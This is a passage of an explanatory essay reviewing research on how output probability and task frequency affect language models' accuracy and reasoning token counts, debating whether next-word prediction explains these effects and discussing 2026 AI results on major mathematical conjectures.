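OpenAI hid the contents of o1's chains of thought but reported how many tokens each one contained. These counts let McCoy and colleagues look for an effect even where accuracy was too high to show one, since a model that always reaches the right answer may still take longer on some questions. On all four tasks that varied the answer's probability, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable.

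It also used far more tokens for the rare cipher than for the common one, and for acronyms made from second letters than for those made from first letters. Its accuracy on the acronyms was 99.9% and 100%, so a reader looking only at accuracy would have thought the two versions equally easy. The token counts were almost identical within each of the other three pairs of tasks.

Later studies support the use of token counts to compare questions. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, found that essentially every model wrote more tokens on harder items. In *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.2's token count grew in proportion to the size of the logical problems it was given, a difference that didn't show in its near-perfect accuracy. Token counts also bear some resemblance to human effort. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) compared them with people's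 response times in arithmetic. People took significantly longer on sums that involve carrying when the sums were written in digits, but not in words, and the token counts of the larger of two open OpenAI models showed much the same pattern.

Token counts are better for comparing two questions given to one model than for comparing two models. *OckBench* (2025) found that token counts varied widely on problems that models rarely solved. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) found almost no correlation between the number of tokens and how efficiently the reasoning was organised. On its puzzles, Kimi K2 used the most tokens and GPT-5 the fewest, yet GPT-5 was the most accurate.

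A token count also doesn't show what the extra tokens were for. A model might use them to decode an improbable message, or to doubt a message it has already decoded correctly. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, saw this kind of doubt in two reasoning models whose chains of thought are visible. They gave DeepSeek-R1 only one coded message, made of nonsense words, and it found the right answer after a long chain in which it repeatedly objected that the result made no sense in English. Alibaba's QwQ-32B often raised the same objection and ran out of tokens before giving a final answer. If o1 did something similar, its longer chains would still reflect the probability of the answer, but would not show that the decoding itself was harder.

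### Results from 2025 and 2026

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of the original test set on the frontier models of 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence comes from studies with other aims, which usually vary the task or the answer but not both.

Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *STRATEGY-INDUCT*, came closest. They reused Prabhakar and colleagues' cipher words at all 25 shifts to test a way of writing better prompts. When simply asked to reason step by step, Llama 3.1 405B decoded 44% of the words and GPT-4o decoded 80%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini decoded 94% to 98%, depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed.

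Task frequency could have had little effect on the highest of these scores, 98.4%. Chen and colleagues used 25 words per shift, or 625 in all, so o3-mini made ten errors. Even if all ten fell on the 22 shifts other than 1, 3 and 13, it would still have decoded 98.2% of the words at those rare shifts. But the test used only the most probable group of words. For o1, the gap between rot-12 and rot-13 appeared only when the answers were less probable, so this test would not have revealed it.

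Models can also favour certain shifts when there is no message to decode. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave random strings of letters to three small non-reasoning models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families and asked which shift had produced them. Every shift was equally plausible, yet each model clearly favoured some. Their preferences also differed, which suggests that the frequency of each shift on the web is not the only cause.

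The probability of the answer has had less testing in newer models. Musawi and Lu had GPT-4o decode 25 texts of real words and 25 of nonsense words at each of several shifts. With an open-ended prompt, GPT-4o wrote out the letters one by one before answering:

| Type of text | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |

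Real words were easier for GPT-4o to decode than nonsense at every shift. The common shift of 3 helped only with real words, as one would expect if GPT-4o had memorised the coded forms of some English words. However, the groups are small, and GPT-4o is not a reasoning model. QwQ-32B, which is a reasoning model, decoded none of the nonsense texts, but the study doesn't report its decoding scores on real words, so the two can't be compared. The researchers left out o1 because of its cost.

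In *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested o1 and other models on realistic private information encrypted with nine ciphers. The models had to work out each rule from three solved examples. On rot-13, o1 scored 60% and DeepSeek-R1 73%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, scored 83%. These scores are weak evidence of how well a model applies a rule it already knows. When the researchers named the cipher, R1's scores rose by about 32 points.

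Li and colleagues found that models often decoded part of a message and filled in the rest with synonyms that suited the context. When the researchers added noise to the 40 most predictable texts, accuracy fell from 59% to 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 24% to 6% for o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model. The embers account predicts a drop like this, although noise may also make a text harder to decode for other reasons.

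Studies of other tasks suggest that the effect of reasoning varies from model to model. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models with questions about complicated sentences, some plausible and some not. At one high level of complexity, turning on reasoning raised Claude's accuracy on the easy questions by 49 points for implausible sentences and 14 for plausible ones. Gemini and DeepSeek gained more on plausible sentences than on implausible ones. The improbable text was in the questions, not the answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about the effect of output probability.

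*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compared riddles with versions that had no trick. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 97% of the riddles but only 48% of the versions without a trick, where it often looked for a clever answer anyway. The later Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 98% and 91%. This test is closer to Wu and colleagues' altered tasks than to the original experiments, but it shows how much such a gap can shrink between model versions.

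The most recent comparison with reasoning switched on and off used letter counting. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reasoning setting made a difference before using it in a study of online shopping. They asked six models five counting questions, 100 times each per setting. Overall accuracy was 80.3% without reasoning and 99.3% with it.

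Two of the questions make a neat pair. "Waspbewwy" is "raspberry" with each *r* changed to *w*, so the letter to count appears three times, in the same positions, in both words. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 100:

| Model | "Raspberry", reasoning off | "Waspbewwy", reasoning off | "Raspberry", reasoning on | "Waspbewwy", reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
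| GPT-5.4-mini | 5 | 9 | 100 | 81 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 98 | 9 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did far better on the real word, and reasoning eliminated the gap. But the correct answer is "three" for both words, so the pair tests how familiar the question is, not how probable the answer is. The test also used only one pair of words, and repeating it 100 times doesn't show whether the result holds for other pairs. The perfect scores could again hide a remaining difference, because accuracy can't go above 100%.

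The two Claude models had no room to improve with reasoning on because they usually spelled the word out in their visible answers even with it off. Sonnet did so 87% of the time and Haiku every time, while GPT-5.4 did so in only 5% of its answers. In 2023, plain prompts usually drew an immediate answer, but if the original tests are rerun, some newer models may write out their steps without being asked.

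## Is next-word prediction the right explanation?

The experiments so far show that probability affects accuracy, but not that next-word prediction is the reason, because none of them compared a next-word predictor with a model trained another way.

### Would any model of text behave like this?

McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, and that any system that learns from statistics would probably be sensitive to how common a task is. They focus on autoregression because it is central to current LLMs, and leave other training objectives to future work.

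*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) also distinguishes two meanings of "autoregression". One is the way a model generates text, in which an early mistake can spoil everything after it. The other is the way it learns, by predicting each token from the true text before it. This method is called teacher forcing, and under it the model never has to build on its own mistakes. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that errors that pile up over a long answer are a symptom of generation. Teacher forcing has a different fault, because a model can fit its training text by using a shortcut and then fail completely on new examples of the same sort. They tested a Transformer and Mamba, a network of another design, on a small planning task, and both failed in this way although the task is easy to learn.

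The argument about embers depends on the training. Bayes' rule compares whole answers, and next-word training is one way to learn how probable a whole answer is, because the probability of a sequence is a product of next-word probabilities:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

A model that learned the same distribution in another way would have the same prior. If its likelihood were also noisy, it should make the same kind of mistake.

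Errors that accumulate during generation can't explain the results by themselves. A model that gets each word right 98% of the time will get a 20-word sentence entirely right about 67% of the time, so long answers are harder than short ones. But the probable and improbable sentences in the cipher test had the same average length, and GPT-4 still did far worse on the improbable ones. Accumulated errors could produce that gap only if they were more common on improbable words, which is the effect that needs explaining.

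The obvious test is to use a model that doesn't predict the next word, such as a diffusion language model. *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?* (2026) describes the usual kind. A training program hides a random share of the words in a passage, and the model learns to restore them. To generate an answer, the model starts with all the words hidden and fills them in over several steps. It still learns what ordinary text looks like, so by McCoy and colleagues' reasoning it should also tend to write "others" instead of "otters".

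Nobody appears to have run the Embers tests on such a model. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) has a suitable design, though it studies the trouble models have reversing a relation they learned in one direction. The researchers trained the small version of GPT-2 to restore hidden words from the words on both sides, so they could compare it with an ordinary next-word predictor built on the same network. Anyone who adapted this design to ciphers would also need to record the order in which the model filled in its answer, since a diffusion model can still work from left to right.

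If the two models showed similar gaps, "embers of text modelling" would be a more accurate name. For now, the evidence supports a claim about statistical learning from text better than one about next-word prediction in particular. The practical warnings are the same whichever explanation is right.

### Does later training change the problem?

Reasoning models raise a different doubt, because developers train them further after the next-word stage. McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, accepts that a model probably behaves as a next-word predictor at the end of that stage, but argues that reinforcement learning changes what it has learned. Next-word training makes a token more probable because it came next in an existing text. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes attempts at a task, a checker scores them, and training makes the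 tokens in successful attempts more probable. The model still produces one token at a time, but its probabilities now depend partly on what works as well as on what people have written.

McGoldrick compares two chess programs. One uses a database of games to predict the move a grandmaster would play. The other has explored every possible game and chooses the move most likely to win. Both produce one move at a time, but only the first is a next-move predictor.

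Real training differs from this analogy because no model tries every possible text, and the texts it does try depend on what it already finds probable. Suppose, for illustration, that a model decodes a probable message correctly in half of its attempts and an improbable one in 1% of them. In 16 attempts, it will almost certainly decode the probable message but has only a 15% chance of decoding the improbable one, so there will often be no success to reward. When it does succeed, the reward counteracts its preference for probable text, since "others" earns nothing if the answer is "otters". Reinforcement learning could therefore reduce the effect of probability without removing it, which would fit o1's results.

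McCoy and colleagues conjecture that the next-word stage matters more than later training because it lasts longer. This is less likely to hold as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training. But they never treated next-word prediction as the only influence. In their few-shot tests, models sometimes did better when the solved examples resembled the question, and McCoy and colleagues concluded that pressures from every stage of training affect an LLM. On that view, a full analysis of a reasoning model has to include its reinforcement learning.

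This reply makes the approach harder to test. If a gap that persists is attributed to next-word prediction and a gap that disappears is attributed to reinforcement learning, no result can count against the approach. Gould and Lewontin made the same complaint about explanations in biology.

Researchers can test the explanation by making predictions before they see the results. For example, if developers reward a model for decoding ciphers, the gap between probable and improbable answers should shrink more on ciphers than on a task they left out, such as moving misplaced articles. The model should also handle a task that is rare on the web but frequent in reinforcement learning the way it handles a common task. Researchers could test both predictions, either of which could fail, on an open model if its developers released versions from before and after reinforcement learning, along with a list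 of the tasks they rewarded. With closed models, outsiders don't know which tasks the developers rewarded, so they can no longer estimate task frequency from web text alone.

In the PNAS paper, McCoy and colleagues wrote that a model seemed to need the ability to run code to handle their tasks well, and they took this as support for their account. That remark is now out of date, because o3-mini has since decoded up to 98% of probable cipher words by reasoning step by step. This result doesn't contradict the comparative predictions, but it shows that it is risky to infer from a training objective what a model will need.

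### Are people any different?

People also make mistakes that depend on what is familiar, so the effects described in "Embers of Autoregression" may not be unique to LLMs. McCoy and colleagues recommend first describing a model on its own terms, using experiments suggested by its training, and then asking which of the patterns people share. They took only the first step and tested no people. They acknowledge that they would need a fair comparison in the same settings to make strong claims about whether these effects make LLMs unlike humans.

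"Embers of Autoregression" cites earlier research in which people did better on a task they had practised than on a similar new one, and found probable sentences easier to process. It suggests that people may still be less sensitive to probability than LLMs are, because they have to do many things besides predict words and can use working memory and deliberate reasoning to apply the same procedure to any shift cipher. That seems plausible for a patient adult with pencil and paper, but the study didn't test it. Reasoning models can now write out their steps, which gives them some of the same advantage.

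*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, October 2026) tested 142 people and 46 LLMs on the same short everyday scenarios, each with two possible completions. In one scenario, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. Both people and models did well on this question. When the soup was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, "colder" was the better answer, but both often got it wrong. Familiar settings also helped with directions. A painting or a city that is north of Ali is still north after Ali turns around. People averaged 64% on such questions when they involved distant places and 58% when they involved nearby objects.

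People averaged 71% overall. Gemma 4 12B, the model that best matched their pattern of answers, averaged 61%, but its results across question types correlated at 0.89 with human accuracy. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the human errors, because people in a second group of 70 tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw a question again. The similarity between people and the model also remained after the researchers accounted for the frequency of word sequences and for how improbable the text was under GPT-2, so a shared preference for probable wording can't be the whole explanation.

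These results weaken the argument that a model can't be reasoning if irrelevant details affect its answers, since the same argument would apply to people. But they are only indirect evidence about the embers. The scenarios depend on knowledge of the world and leave some room for interpretation, whereas a cipher has one right answer. The strongest models, DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%), also matched the human answers less closely.

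Logic is a closer parallel, because an argument's form determines whether it is valid. Ku and colleagues cite studies in which both people and LLMs were more likely to call an argument valid when they would accept its conclusion anyway. Nobody appears to have given people the original cipher test, which would show whether they also decode plausible messages much more accurately than strange ones. The result might depend heavily on how much time and paper people had.

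### What "next-word predictor" leaves out

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) that people confuse levels of optimisation when they call an LLM "just a next-word predictor" to suggest that it can't really think. Evolution shaped people for survival and reproduction, and gave them brains that learn partly by predicting what their senses will report next. But someone adding two numbers thinks about carrying the one, not about reproduction or the next sensation. Similarly, AI companies train models by next-token prediction, but the procedures a model learns this way need not look like guesses about words.

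Alexander's example is a study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is itself a next-token task. Anthropic's researchers found that the model represents quantities such as the current character count as positions along a helix in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the helix. Training on prediction produced this mechanism, but nobody could have worked it out from the training objective.

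McCoy and colleagues need not dispute any of this, because the two arguments are mostly about different questions. Alexander also expects people and AI systems to differ depending on what each learned to predict and the strengths and weaknesses that resulted, which is close to the teleological approach.

Ku and colleagues sort these questions by Marr's levels and place the Embers work at the computational level. At this level, researchers use the training objective to predict behaviour, such as GPT-4's accuracy at counting letters, which was 97% when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29. To learn what procedure GPT-4 uses to count, they have to work at the algorithmic level, for instance by studying its errors as a psychologist would. The implementation level concerns how the network's units and connections carry out that procedure. Ku and colleagues also distinguish competence, an underlying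 ability, from performance on a particular test. The 17% score measures performance, and may not mean that GPT-4 lacks the ability to count.

"Embers of Autoregression" claims that the training objective makes some things harder than others for a model, whereas the slogan treats the objective as a limit on what a model can do. The PNAS paper's wording may have encouraged this confusion, because its conclusion states that language models are statistical next-word prediction systems. But McCoy and colleagues also write that, from this perspective, it is remarkable that LLMs can decode rot-13 at all.

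### The debate over open conjectures

The Simons Institute, a centre for theoretical computer science in Berkeley, announced a "Sparks/Embers" debate between Bubeck and McCoy for 5 December 2024, on whether scaling up current LLMs would be enough to resolve major open conjectures. In OpenAI's podcast episode *What happens now that AI is good at math?* (2026), Bubeck, who now works at OpenAI, recalled a debate on this question from about that time but did not name his opponent or the venue. He said that about 80% of the audience answered no at the start and that the room was split about evenly by the end. He also said that the question was wrong to focus on scaling alone, because OpenAI's progress in mathematics had come from many kinds of research.

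Nothing in the Embers paper requires its readers to vote no, since its comparisons don't put any particular conjecture out of reach.

AI systems resolved several such conjectures in 2026. In May, an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years, and that OpenAI followed in September with a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics. In October, OpenAI released more than 370 further results. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that they included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems.

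On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. It is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct after running several independent checkers (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) describes this as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

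These proofs show that systems built on LLMs can resolve major open conjectures, but not whether scaling the LLMs of 2024 would have been enough, because developers also changed how they trained and used the models. The amount of human help varied too. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found that proof without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. But most of OpenAI's October results came from single prompts, according to reporting that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

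The proofs also show that a system trained on next-word prediction can do more than repeat what it has read. Nobody had written these proofs before, so no model could have copied them from its training text. Aaronson made fun of the opposite view in the title of a post, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

On the Bayesian account, a checker such as Lean can help here because it acts like a perfect likelihood, giving a score of zero to every wrong proof, however plausible it looks. But a checker isn't always necessary. In *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Quanta Magazine asked whether the unit distance proof had relied on anything outside the model's chain of thought, such as Lean. Bubeck replied that the model reasons as a human would, and that humans don't use Lean when they reason.

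None of these results tests the prediction about output probability, because a test would have to compare probable and improbable answers to the same kind of question. A system can solve very hard problems and still fail on easy ones. In the same year, for example, GPT-5.4 failed on "waspbewwy" with reasoning turned off.

### Is it reasoning?

Researchers still disagree about how the models reach such results. Quanta Magazine interviewed several of them in July 2026, after the unit distance proof but before the later ones. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that chains of thought improve accuracy, but that the written steps don't necessarily reflect what happens inside the model, and that many of them can be removed without harm. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University suspects that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which is between pattern matching and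 reasoning but closer to pattern matching. The intermediate words would then work like mumbling to jog one's memory, and their meaning would hardly matter. In one of his group's experiments, replacing a model's correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones did not lower its performance.

The cipher experiments of Prabhakar and colleagues support only part of this view. GPT-4 needed to write out the actual decoded letters, so the content of its steps mattered on this task.

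Some of the later proofs are also hard to describe as retrieval. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, told Aaronson that the proof introduces a completely new and bizarre code (a mathematical scheme for encoding information). Kambhampati's hypothesis could still be right if retrieval includes building new things out of familiar parts, but then it is less clear how retrieval differs from reasoning.

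Bubeck's rebuttal of the critics' evidence in Quanta Magazine concerns a different paper, Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on some surprisingly simple problems. Bubeck attributed the collapse to a training quirk in now-obsolete models, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have it. McCoy and colleagues predicted differences in accuracy rather than a collapse, so his explanation doesn't answer them.

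Mitchell is concerned that people can't trust models in fields where answers are hard to verify unless the models are right for the right reasons. The proof checker Lean will reject a false proof however convincing it looks, but someone reading a message decoded by a model usually has no such check.
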